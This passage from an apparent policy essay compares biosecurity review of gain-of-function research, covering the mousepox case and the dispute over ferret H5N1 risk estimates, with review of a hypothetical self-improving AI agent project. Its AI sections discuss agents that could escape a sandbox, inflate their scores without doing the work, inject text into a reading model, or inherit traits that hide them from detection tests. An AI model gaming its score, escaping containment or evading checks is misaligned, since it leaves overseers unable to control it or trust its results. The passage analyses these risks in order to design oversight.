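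The committee could not copy the wording of the biological outcomes directly. Most of them compare the result with the original agent, as in increased stability, and in the test project every successful agent is supposed to improve on its parent. An entry for any increase in ability would therefore flag most of the run, but limiting the entry to large increases would miss gradual ones. For example, if the first agent solves 20% of its tasks and each generation adds one percentage point, an agent 60 generations later will solve 80%, but an entry for gains of ten points over the parent would not apply to any of its ancestors. A fixed level of ability, like OpenAI's, avoids this problem.

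Testing agents and deleting those that fail can also change what the run produces. Suppose that 50 agents acquire a dangerous ability and the team's test detects it in 45 of them, which the team deletes. The other five stay in the archive and can become parents. If their descendants inherit whatever hid the ability from the test, the same test may catch hardly any of them, even though it caught 90% of the original group. The list of select agents does not have this problem, because viruses stored in a freezer do not adapt to it. When the team detects a dangerous agent, it should delete the agent and also search its relatives with different tests.

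The list would also need frequent revision. American officials must review the July 2026 policy at least every four years, but at the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, the test project would produce all of its 5,000 agents in about two and a half years. The policy mentions mirror organisms in a footnote, 19 months after a published warning about them. In that time, the project would produce about 3,300 agents.

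The list would cover more if it included an entry for any agent whose behaviour the committee cannot explain. That entry would catch some unknown kinds of harm and require the members to keep studying the run, but it would also flag many harmless agents that had found a clever way to edit files. It would miss an agent that writes ordinary-looking code with slightly worse security, because the committee would think it understood that agent.

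## The standard of foresight: what reviewers must be able to anticipate

When a policy lists the outcomes that require review, a project is reviewed only if someone thinks one of them might happen. Almost any experiment could conceivably go wrong, so officials also have to decide how likely a dangerous result must look before the rules apply. From 2012, American policies used the phrase "reasonably anticipated" for this threshold. The July 2026 policy replaced the phrase with another term that kept much of its meaning.

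### From "reasonably anticipated" to "substantial risk"

ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page from the preparedness office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), reproduces the 2012 definition of DURC. The definition covers research that, "based on current understanding, can be reasonably anticipated" to yield something that others could directly misapply. This standard is fair to scientists, since nobody can foresee a danger that current science gives no hint of, but it also means that such a danger does not trigger a review.

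HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), which put the P3CO framework into practice, also used the phrase "reasonably anticipated" without defining it. Officials had to decide whether a project was reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. To qualify, the pathogen had to be "likely" to spread widely among people and "likely" to make many of them seriously ill. Officials therefore had to judge both what a project would involve and how dangerous the pathogen would be. Both judgments were uncertain, and two careful officials could easily disagree about them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, had already complained that the dual-use label did not clearly identify which research needed more scrutiny.

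In 2024 the U.S. Government defined a reasonably anticipated outcome as one that people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes outcomes they consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This establishes whose foresight counts and sets the threshold somewhere between highly unlikely and probable. It doesn't give a number, so one panel might call a 1% chance non-trivial while another might require 10%.

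The July 2026 policy has two bars. Research counts as DGOF research, which federal money may not support, if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome and could seriously harm society. Research that "could potentially result" in such an outcome, with the same possible harm to society, is potential DGOF research and needs national review. The U.S. government defines "has the potential" in the words the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", so outcomes that experts think possible but highly unlikely stay outside. (A lawyer might argue that "could potentially result" is a different phrase and has no such exclusion, but that is probably not what the drafters meant.)

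| Policy or bill | Wording | How likely the outcome must look | Does an unexpected result count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURC policy, 2012 | "can be reasonably anticipated" | No figure | Not under these words |
| P3CO framework, 2017 | "reasonably anticipated" | Undefined | Not under these words |
| 2024 policy | "reasonably anticipated to result, or does result" | Non-trivial in the eyes of relevant experts | Yes |
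| Senate bill, 2025 | "may enhance" | Any real possibility, if read literally | Not under these words |
| July 2026 policy, DGOF | "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" | Substantial, but undefined | Yes |
| July 2026 policy, potential DGOF | "could potentially result" | Non-trivial, on the likely reading | It can move the project into the DGOF category |

The bill in the table is the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full Senate in September 2025. Its definition of gain-of-function research sets the lowest likelihood threshold of all, but applies only to "high-consequence" pathogens, many of which the bill names. This limit makes the low threshold easier to accept.

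Suppose an influenza experiment might make a virus spread more easily, with serious consequences if it did. If experts put the chance at one in 10,000, the experiment would presumably need no review under the July 2026 policy. At 10%, it would go to the national body, and at 60% it would be ineligible for federal funding. The policy does not specify where between 10% and 60% a risk becomes substantial. Under the word "seeks", a scientist who is trying to make the virus spread more easily is doing DGOF research even if the attempt will probably fail.

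"Achieves" refers to what actually happened. A scientist can attest in good faith that a project belongs to neither category, and the project can still become DGOF research when the result arrives. The scientist must then stop and report it. The 2024 policy already had a similar clause, "or does result". The word doesn't help anyone foresee the result, but it prevents an honest mistake in the application from permanently settling the status of the work. Scientists can still be penalised under the July 2026 policy for failing to recognise and report DGOF research that nobody anticipated. Recognising an unfamiliar kind of harm may be nearly as hard as predicting it.

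All these standards apply to one project at a time, so they can miss dangerous results even when experts judge every project correctly. The Federation of American Scientists observes that scientists carry out thousands of experiments a year that genetically modify organisms and viruses, so a few unexpected results, including some that could be misused, are to be expected. Suppose 5,000 experiments a year each have a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous surprise. Experts could fairly call a surprise highly unlikely in each experiment, so none would need review, but about five surprises would still occur each year.

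### The mousepox experiment

The best-known surprise of this sort came from research on pest control. Ron Jackson, one of the scientists, told Selgelid and Weir in an interview that some part of Australia has an outbreak of mice every three or four years. Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues wanted a virus that would spread from mouse to mouse and make the animals infertile, so they altered mousepox, which infects mice naturally, in a way they hoped would have that effect.

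The altered virus killed the mice instead. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes the deaths of naturally resistant and recently vaccinated mice as the biggest surprise. *Dual-use decision making* reports death rates of 100% among unprotected and vaccinated mice and 60% among genetically resistant ones, though other accounts give a lower figure for vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and this raised the fear that somebody might use the finding to make a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop.

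Some members of the team said the result had completely surprised them. Critics replied that earlier studies of related viruses, including some by the same scientists or their former colleagues, had pointed towards it. BioCentury's *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001), published within weeks of the announcement, described the virus's lethality as "not surprising" to anyone who knew the immunology.

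Selgelid and Weir asked the scientists this question. Jackson said a group in England had made a similar change to vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccines. He said the altered virus was lethal, but "you have to very carefully read their paper" to notice. Ramshaw agreed that an earlier study had found the altered vaccinia more virulent in mice. He pointed out that vaccinia, unlike mousepox, is not a natural mouse pathogen.

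Given the concessions in these answers, the critics have a fairly strong case that someone who had read the English paper closely could have expected a more dangerous virus. They have a weaker case that the same reader would have expected it to overcome vaccination, which was the alarming part. BioCentury also expressed its confidence after the result was public, and people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

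The dispute shows that "current understanding" is ambiguous. It could mean everything in print, which would make an applicant responsible for an obscure result in another group's paper, or it could mean what a competent specialist would have in mind, which might exclude that result. The 2024 definition is closer to the second reading because it refers to what relevant experts would generally expect, but it is unclear which experts are relevant. An immunologist might well have worried about this virus when a specialist in mouse fertility would not.

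The July 2026 policy would probably have caught the project, partly by luck. A virus that spreads infertility arguably has more harmful consequences for mice than ordinary mousepox, and it could damage wildlife if it spread too far. Reviewers might therefore have examined the project for its intended effect, and an immunologist among them could have raised the other possibility. If nobody had, the policy's word "achieves" would have covered the project once the vaccinated mice died, provided the scientists recognised the implications for smallpox.

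Publishing the result made similar results easier to foresee. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that the Australian government judged publication safer largely because another group might otherwise make a comparable change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Since 2001, any competent reviewer of such a proposal should be able to anticipate the danger.

### How well specialists predict results

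The "reasonably anticipated" standard depends on experts being able to predict results reasonably well. Direct tests of this ability are rare in biosecurity, because a fair test would have to compare written predictions about many dangerous experiments with the later results. Better evidence comes from other fields.

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked cancer researchers to predict what would happen when other laboratories repeated published experiments. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect. None of the five repeats that had reported results found one. Researchers with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate than the others.

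Five studies are too few to measure anyone's accuracy well. The task also differed from a biosecurity review, since the researchers were judging whether a reported effect was real. But it was easier in one respect, because they knew the method and had already seen one result, while a reviewer of the mousepox proposal would have had to think of a result that the applicants had not mentioned.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at forecasting. The AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across this forecast and three others about AI tests, the specialists gave the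 actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

These four questions were closely related, so they count as fewer than four separate failures. A single occurrence of an event given a 2.3% chance also doesn't prove the forecaster wrong. Still, the errors were all in the same direction. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), from the same institute, reports that recent test scores suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

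The institute's longer forecasts can't be scored yet. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These estimates are close, but both groups have been wrong about the same questions before.

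Under a vague standard, the olympiad forecasts could have led to opposite decisions. If a committee treated anything above 5% as non-trivial, the specialists' 8.6% would have triggered a review and the superforecasters' 2.3% would not. Superforecasters might generally be better judges of probability, and a committee would have had good reason to trust them. It would be safer to review a project if any well-informed group of experts puts the probability of a serious outcome above the threshold, though this would mean reviewing more harmless projects.

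### Does novelty defeat foresight?

Poor forecasts might improve with practice. A more radical objection is that an open-ended system defeats any standard of foresight, however good the forecasters are. The objection can be put together from two papers, though neither draws the full conclusion:

1. Later artifacts become less and less predictable to an observer who stops learning.
2. Advance review depends on a prediction that an observer makes before the artifacts exist.
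3. Reviewers therefore cannot anticipate the harmful artifacts, and advance review fails.

Sheth and colleagues imagine an open-ended system that produces a series of scientific discoveries. Some may be benign, while others, such as discoveries that make dangerous biological agents possible, may pose severe risks. Nobody can tell at the start which discoveries will come later. Better reviewers would not remove this difficulty, because novelty is part of what makes the system open-ended. If reviewers could foresee everything it would produce, it would not be open-ended for them, and there would be much less reason to run it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a fixed reward, so an observer can at least predict that high-reward behaviour will become more common. Sheth and colleagues argue that observers cannot predict even this much about an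 open-ended system, because it has no fixed objective.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why the details of what an open-ended search will produce are so hard to foresee. The designer sets up incentives and an environment but does not specify the product, so the job is more like regulating an economy than designing a machine. Small changes at the start can affect the whole process. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it led to human intelligence and birth control. People have also been bad at predicting how interventions affect ecosystems. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that Australians released to control a pest did great ecological damage without controlling the pest.

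This is a serious argument, and its first step is true by definition for a system that is genuinely open-ended. One part of the mathematics needs a small correction. Write P_t(A) for the probability that an observer who has studied the artifacts up to time t gives to artifact A. Sheth and colleagues infer from the novelty condition that for every t < t′ there is a still later t* such that

E[P_t(A_t′)] > E[P_t(A_t*)].

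A rise in the observer's average loss, or surprise, does not strictly support the further claim that the average probability the observer gives to the artifact that actually appears also falls. Suppose the observer always gives the earlier artifact that appears a probability of 1/4, which is 2 bits of surprise. The later artifact is equally likely to be one the observer gave a probability of 1/2 (1 bit) or 1/32 (5 bits). Average surprise rises to 3 bits, but average probability also rises, to about 0.27. The argument still holds because rising surprise is enough to support it.

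The test project only partly fits the first step. Its score on programming tasks is a fixed objective, so reviewers can predict that later agents in the archive will tend to be better at programming, but not how they will improve.

The first step also concerns an observer who stops learning, but reviewers can keep learning. Anyone who uses the definition of open-endedness to show that review fails must also accept the other half of that definition, learnability, which means that continued study improves prediction. In the invented example from the first section, an observer gives an artifact n steps ahead a probability of 1/(1 + n). A committee that approved all 5,000 agents of the test project at the start would face about 12.3 bits of surprise at the last one. If it approved 100 agents at a time and studied each block before approving the next, it would never face more than about 6.7 bits.

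But at the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, 100 agents would appear in about 17 days, and a committee reading part-time may need longer than that to learn a pattern, even one it could learn in principle. The run would have to wait for the committee. Sheth and colleagues suggest another aid, a limit on how much successive artifacts may change. This would make each block easier to study but slow the discoveries that the team hopes for.

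The second step is weaker than it looks, because the loss in the definition measures how well an observer predicts the artifact itself, while reviewers mainly need to predict whether the artifact will be harmful, and in what way. For example, a beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves.

Suppose the committee considers 1,024 designs equally likely for agent 100, and 1,048,576 equally likely for agent 1,000. The surprise is 10 bits for agent 100 and 20 bits for agent 1,000. If 1% of the designs in each group could break out of the sandbox, the committee's estimate of that risk is 1% for both agents, even though agent 1,000 is much harder to predict.

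Biological AI models are a case where people could predict a kind of ability without predicting the model's output. Bloomfield and colleagues report that leaving viral data out of the training of two models made them worse at tasks involving viruses. Further training on viruses that infect people made one of the models better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The researchers call this evidence early and want more tests. But a reviewer could use it to anticipate that training a model on such data would make it more capable in a dangerous area, even if the reviewer couldn't name any variant the model would identify.

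Ecoffet and colleagues think that open-ended searches may have higher-level regularities that people could predict and use, even when they can't predict the individual products. Breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations, so selection can sometimes push a living population reliably in a chosen direction. It is an open question whether the regularities in AI systems are strong enough to support a safety decision, and the 1% in the example could easily rise as the agents became more capable.

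Reviewers also have to know of a kind of harm before they can predict it. A committee in 2018 could not have estimated the share of agents capable of prompt injection, because it would not have had the concept of prompt injection. The argument still mostly holds for kinds of harm that reviewers do not yet know about.

The third step doesn't follow logically, because a surprising result need not be harmful. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements, for example, were unplanned but dull. A perfectly predictable program can also do great damage. But a defender of the argument could reply that reviewers are supposed to give some assurance of safety and can't do so for an artifact they know nothing about.

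That reply is right if applicants have to show that their work is safe. Under the "reasonably anticipated" standard, however, research is reviewed only if experts expect a dangerous outcome with some likelihood, so applicants avoid review when the experts have no idea what will happen. NIH's earlier rules for shotgun experiments treated such ignorance as a reason for stronger containment.

The argument from novelty shows that advance review will work badly for an open-ended system if reviewers assume that an outcome nobody expects is unlikely. The gap between what people expect and what is likely will widen as the run goes on. The argument does not show that advance review must fail.

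### A statement the applicants could sign

If the test project needed a written attestation like the one in the July 2026 policy, its applicants could not honestly sign a statement that they expected no dangerous outcome. Nor could they honestly describe what the run would produce. They could sign something like this:

> The team expects most working agents to make modest changes to how they read files, edit code and check their work, and it expects many agents to fail. It cannot describe the best final agent. It expects at least one agent to raise its score without doing the work, because an agent in a similar system has already done so. The team thinks it unlikely, though not highly unlikely over the whole run, that an agent will reach a computer outside the sandbox, or that text in an agent's log will change the behaviour of the model that reads it. The team knows of no way to estimate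 the chance of a harm not mentioned here, and it does not claim that this chance is small. This statement covers the first 100 agents. Before making more, the team will compare it with what happened and write a new one.

The second paragraph would meet a "reasonably anticipated" standard by itself if the committee's list included tampering with the score. The third would probably meet it too, but only because the team considered the whole run. Suppose a run has 5,000 independent agents, each with a one in 5,000 chance of getting out. An applicant could truthfully write "highly unlikely" on a separate form for each agent, even though the chance of at least one escape would be about 63%. The committee should therefore insist on estimates for the whole run as well as for each block.

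The team could improve its estimates before signing with an experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues propose. The team would run the search for a while, then copy it and let each copy continue with different random choices. If ten copies of a 100-agent run all developed much the same abilities, the team could predict those abilities with more confidence. If each developed different abilities, the committee would know that the team's forecast was unreliable. The experiment would be less informative about rare dangers. Even if no agent escaped in any of the ten copies, the chance of an escape in a run of that length could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

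The fourth paragraph is the hardest for a committee to use. It describes neither a non-trivial likelihood nor a highly unlikely outcome, so the definitions of 2024 and 2026 don't cover it. A committee would do better to require the paragraph from every applicant, and to set containment as if the unknown harm might occur, than to refuse every project that includes one. Honest applicants would have to write it for any open-ended system, so refusing those projects would favor applicants who left it out.

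## Weighing uncertain risks against uncertain benefits

Reviewers who think an experiment might produce something dangerous still have to decide whether to allow it. Refusing every experiment with a risk would end most research on pathogens, including the work that leads to vaccines. Under the P3CO framework of 2017, American health officials therefore compared each project's risks with its likely benefits. This comparison requires estimates of both, and in the best-known dispute the published estimates of one risk differ by a factor of about 40 million.

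### The P3CO process and its four decisions

After scientific reviewers had judged a proposal on merit, the funding agency sent it to a panel at HHS if the agency reasonably anticipated that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The proposal went with a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks. The panel was meant to include people from fields such as biosafety, law, ethics and public health. It could recommend funding, refusal, or funding with changes to the experiments or extra precautions, and the agency then decided.

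HHS gave the panel eight criteria. Independent experts had to find the research sound, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. The benefits to society had to justify the risks, and there could be no safer, feasible method that would answer the question equally well. The scientists and their institution had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents, and they had to communicate the results responsibly. The grant had to allow continuing oversight, and the research had to be ethically justifiable. A project had to meet all eight criteria, so a large benefit could not make up for an unsafe laboratory.

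An experiment can pass the criterion about safer methods even when a safer alternative would be better overall. Suppose an experiment has 100 units of benefit and 50 of risk, while an alternative has 90 of benefit and 1 of risk. The alternative is better, with a net benefit of 89 against 50. But it would not answer the question equally well, so the riskier experiment passes the criterion. The riskier experiment also passes the comparison of risk and benefit, because its benefit exceeds its risk.

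HHS lists four projects that went through the process.

| Referred | Subject | Panel's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Funding released in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funding released in 2019 |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed | Only the other work received money |
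| 2024 | Not public, mostly enhanced-pathogen work | Enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed | No funding |

The 2014 pause interrupted the first two projects, which had won funding in 2013. For both, the panel concluded that no safer method would work as well and recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks.

The panel turned down the dangerous part of two of the four projects, so it was evidently willing to refuse. But four decisions in about seven years are too few to show whether the panel judged well, and HHS's summary gives no estimate of the risk or benefit of any project.

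### Two calculations of the same risk

The best-known dispute was about the H5N1 bird flu experiments in ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, wanted officials to put numbers on the danger, and offered an example of how to do it:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does

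The first term, the rate of laboratory infections, comes from American records from 2004 to 2010. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The second term is the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. One simulation put it at 10 to 20%, and simpler models gave 5 to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by 5% and by 60% gives a chance of a pandemic between 0.01% and 0.12% per laboratory-year.

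For the third term, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60% of those infected. These assumptions give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, but the article reports 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from them. Their final estimate was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over many possible years. In nearly all of them nobody outside the laboratory would die, but in very rare ones millions would.

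They acknowledged that the estimate could be too high, because many laboratories doing such work take extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels and some countries have weaker standards.

Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch ferret experiments, replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that historical averages ignored the precautions in his own laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. His workers were all vaccinated against H5N1 and handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets. He started from the same American records but noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus. The table compares the two calculations for a laboratory with ten workers.

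| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker becomes infected, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Under 1 in 7,000 | 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Divides by 10 | 10 times |
| Vaccination prevents infection | No adjustment | Divides by about 3 | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | No adjustment | Divides by 5 | 5 times |
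| Infection spreads, before precautions | 5–60% | 5–60% | None |
| Treated worker gives off less virus | No adjustment | Divides by 100 | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Divides by 100 | 100 times |
| Virus spreads less well in people | No adjustment | Divides by 2 | 2 times |
| Resulting chance per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 830 | Under 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million times |

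Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. He also thought the assumed death toll was unrealistic, though he gave no figure of his own. A lower toll would have made little difference, because even with 1.6 billion deaths, his probability implies at most about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

The accident records account for very little of the gap. Two divisions by 100 contribute a factor of about 10,000 to the 40-million-fold total, and both lower the estimated chance that an infected worker passes the virus on. Fouchier cites clinical and animal studies for the first. For the second, quarantine, he reasoned that an isolated worker would meet one person or nobody instead of about 100.

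### What the replies changed

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed almost every step of Fouchier's risk estimate. They pointed out that zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to about 0.15% (3 divided by 2,044), close to the 0.2% they had started with. They called his division by 10 for better facilities arbitrary. They also argued that he had counted some of the protection from vaccination and prompt treatment twice, because the historical rate already reflected these measures for many pathogens. Clinical data suggested to them that treatment and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, but only if someone noticed the infection in time.

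The benefit of quarantine depends heavily on noticing infections. If quarantine reduces spread a hundredfold but one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the average reduction is only about ninefold, and those unnoticed infections account for nearly all the remaining risk.

Their best objection, though, concerned accidents outside the original laboratory. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent out dangerous material believing that it was harmless or did not contain a dangerous flu virus. Vaccinating staff in the original laboratory does not protect the people who open the package. If a laboratory has a one in 100,000 chance each year of infecting someone this way, and the infection has a 5% chance of spreading, the combined risk is one in 2 million per year. That is still small, but it is more than 10,000 times Fouchier's figure for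 the entire laboratory.

The 33-billion-year figure covers only the best-guarded path to a pandemic, so it is not a credible estimate of the total risk. Multiplying a chain of small probabilities can make that path look almost impossible, but it does not account for the risk from other paths. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures probably overstate the risk at a laboratory like Fouchier's, as they partly conceded, but nobody had the data to say by how much.

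### The Gryphon assessment

NIH commissioned a much larger study from Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis company. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the contract was worth $1.1 million and the report ran to 1,001 pages. Gryphon's analysts examined the benefits of research on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, as well as the risks of accidents and deliberate misuse.

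*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) compares modified viruses with natural ones, and gain-of-function experiments with other ways of getting the same benefits. It does not try to settle the absolute risk. If an accident is equally likely with either virus, the comparison does not depend on the accident's unknown probability.

The results helped sort experiments by risk. Making bird flu spread better between people could greatly increase the risk, because natural strains spread too poorly to cause a pandemic. In the main analysis of accidents, the only other change to bird flu that increased the risk was making strains grow to unusually high concentrations, which raised the chance of laboratory infection. The worst combination was a flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected, which would be more dangerous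 than any known natural strain. Every other combination was less dangerous than the 1918 virus.

Gryphon's findings on theft and sabotage got less attention than they probably deserved. Someone who secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, whose employer monitors staff health. One such act every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents, so Casagrande recommended giving security as much consideration as safety.

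The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, used the study to prepare its recommendations. In the draft *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an NSABB working group praised the analysis but described serious limits. A tenfold increase in a minute risk may not matter, while a small increase in a large risk might. Twofold differences probably fell within the uncertainty of the data. The results also depended on which strain was used for comparison. Gryphon had compared modified pandemic flu with the 1918 virus, which is so dangerous that few changes could make it much worse. For example, a modified strain with 12 units of risk would be 1.2 times as risky as a 1918 virus rated at 10, but six times as risky as a milder strain rated at 2.

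The most serious limitation was in Gryphon's treatment of benefits, which it described in words without estimating how likely they were or how much good they would do. The working group concluded that a proposed project's risks and benefits could not be compared directly.

NSABB's working group recommended comparing risks and benefits case by case. It found that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed more oversight: those that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It recommended that a multidisciplinary panel review these studies before funding, and said some should not go ahead because their benefits would not justify their risks. It also suggested that the government consider collecting data on laboratory accidents, so that later reviewers would have better figures. The 2017 P3CO framework used almost the same two criteria.

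### Uncertain benefits and safer alternatives

Some benefits of gain-of-function research are fairly concrete. Gryphon found that making flu viruses grow better was essential for producing enough vaccine, and that adapting coronaviruses to laboratory animals was critical for studying the diseases they cause and developing treatments. But other experiments worried people more, and the P3CO framework exempted work on high-growth vaccine strains.

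The main practical benefit claimed for the ferret experiments was surveillance. If scientists know which mutations help bird flu to spread between mammals, officials can watch for them in nature and prepare vaccines early. CDC experts reported sending teams to Cambodia after such mutations appeared in H5N1 viruses there. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that acting on a warning does not show that the warning was right. The 2009 pandemic strain killed more than 100,000 people although it lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so officials relying on that mutation might have focused on other strains. According to Casagrande's summary, other kinds of data contributed more to judging a virus's pandemic potential, but gain-of-function data were particularly helpful when a virus first appeared.

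Doubt about whether ferret results apply to people weakens both the case that these experiments are dangerous and the case that they are useful. In the critics' example, only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets are dangerous to people. The risk of making the strains is then a quarter of what it would be if all of them were dangerous, which may still be too high. But officials who use the results to identify threatening viruses will be wrong three times out of four. A scientist therefore cannot easily argue that the ferret strains are harmless to people and also a good guide to the next human pandemic. In *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015) compiled 240 estimates and found that transmission in ferrets explained 66% of the variation between flu subtypes in people. This makes ferrets a better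 guide than the critics' example assumes, and it also makes the strains harder to dismiss as harmless.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had a more general complaint, which was that people compared the experiments with doing nothing. Money and laboratory time spent on one project are not available for another, so the proper comparison is between two whole programmes of research:

benefit with the experiments − benefit of spending the same resources elsewhere > added risk

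Dangerous experiments might bring benefits nobody can foresee, but so might the research that would replace them. The chance of unforeseen benefits is therefore a reason to do science in general, but not to prefer the dangerous kind. This argument seems right unless someone can show that one approach produces more useful surprises than another.

Safer alternatives have limits. According to Gillum and colleagues, virologists warn that less hazardous substitutes often fail to reproduce how the real virus infects, persists and provokes an immune response. NSABB's working group also noted that Gryphon had examined the benefits of the alternatives more thoroughly than their risks.

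Research can distribute risks and benefits unfairly even when its total benefits outweigh its total risks. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) lists the global distribution of risks and benefits among the issues raised at a symposium in December 2014. Gryphon found that a drug-resistant flu strain would make a pandemic worse only in rich countries, because only they have large stockpiles of the drugs. Research that leads to better flu drugs would presumably help the same countries most, while a laboratory pandemic would reach everybody, including people who, unlike laboratory workers, never agreed to the risk.

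### The cost of refusing

Defenders of the research reply that refusing it also leads to deaths. Seasonal flu kills up to 500,000 people a year, and Fouchier points out that natural pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the last century. If an experiment would help prevent or lessen one of them, people will die because a reviewer blocked it, although no one will be able to identify them.

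A rough calculation can show how large the benefits would need to be, though it cannot settle this argument. Suppose that a natural pandemic has a one in 30 chance of starting each year, and that a laboratory pandemic would be equally bad. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, a year's work in one laboratory would have to prevent harm equal to 0.3% to 3.6% of that expected from natural pandemics in a year to offset its risk. If the laboratory virus were ten times deadlier, the work would have to prevent 3% to 36%. On Fouchier's figure, almost any benefit would be enough. People who disagree about the experiments may therefore agree about their benefits and differ only over the accident rate.

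The July 2026 policy replaced case-by-case weighing with a general judgment about the most dangerous work. It holds that in some "clear cases" the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should ever do such research. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya described the banned research as a danger to American lives and national security.

Many infectious-disease specialists think the judgment is wrong, or at least too broad. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, says in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending the research completely "undermines our primary defense". The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted investment in safer facilities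 and training instead. MacKenzie notes in *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* that the policy may also affect privately funded work.

The critics are right that a vague category can discourage useful research that nobody meant to ban. But in their published comments they do not identify any vaccine or warning the country will lose, or estimate how many lives it would have saved. Bhattacharya did not estimate the danger in his announcement either. A category-wide ban is easiest to defend if no research in the category has a plausible benefit that could match its risk, and that depends on the accident rates that Fouchier and Lipsitch could not agree on.

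### What the test project can put numbers on

The committee reviewing the test project could break the risk into a similar chain: the chance that an agent gets out of the sandbox, the chance that it keeps running outside, and the damage it would then do. The committee would weigh this risk against the value of the final agent, minus the value of what the team could have achieved by safer means.

| Term | Evidence available | Main gap |
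|---|---|---|
| An agent gets out | No harmful behaviour reported in the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding runs, and several breakouts in hacking tests elsewhere | No count of comparable runs without a breakout |
| It keeps running outside | Almost none | Depends on which language models it can reach |
| Damage | A few incidents | No clear upper limit |
| Ability of the final agent | Darwin Gödel Machine's test scores | The test project would run much longer |
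| Public value of that ability | None | Depends on who uses the agent and for what |
| Result of a safer method | Scores of agents designed by people | Future progress of both methods |

A statistical bound hardly helps with the first term. Even if later agents resembled earlier ones, finding no escapes among the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 agents on SWE-bench would be compatible with as many as 180 escapes in a run of 5,000 agents.

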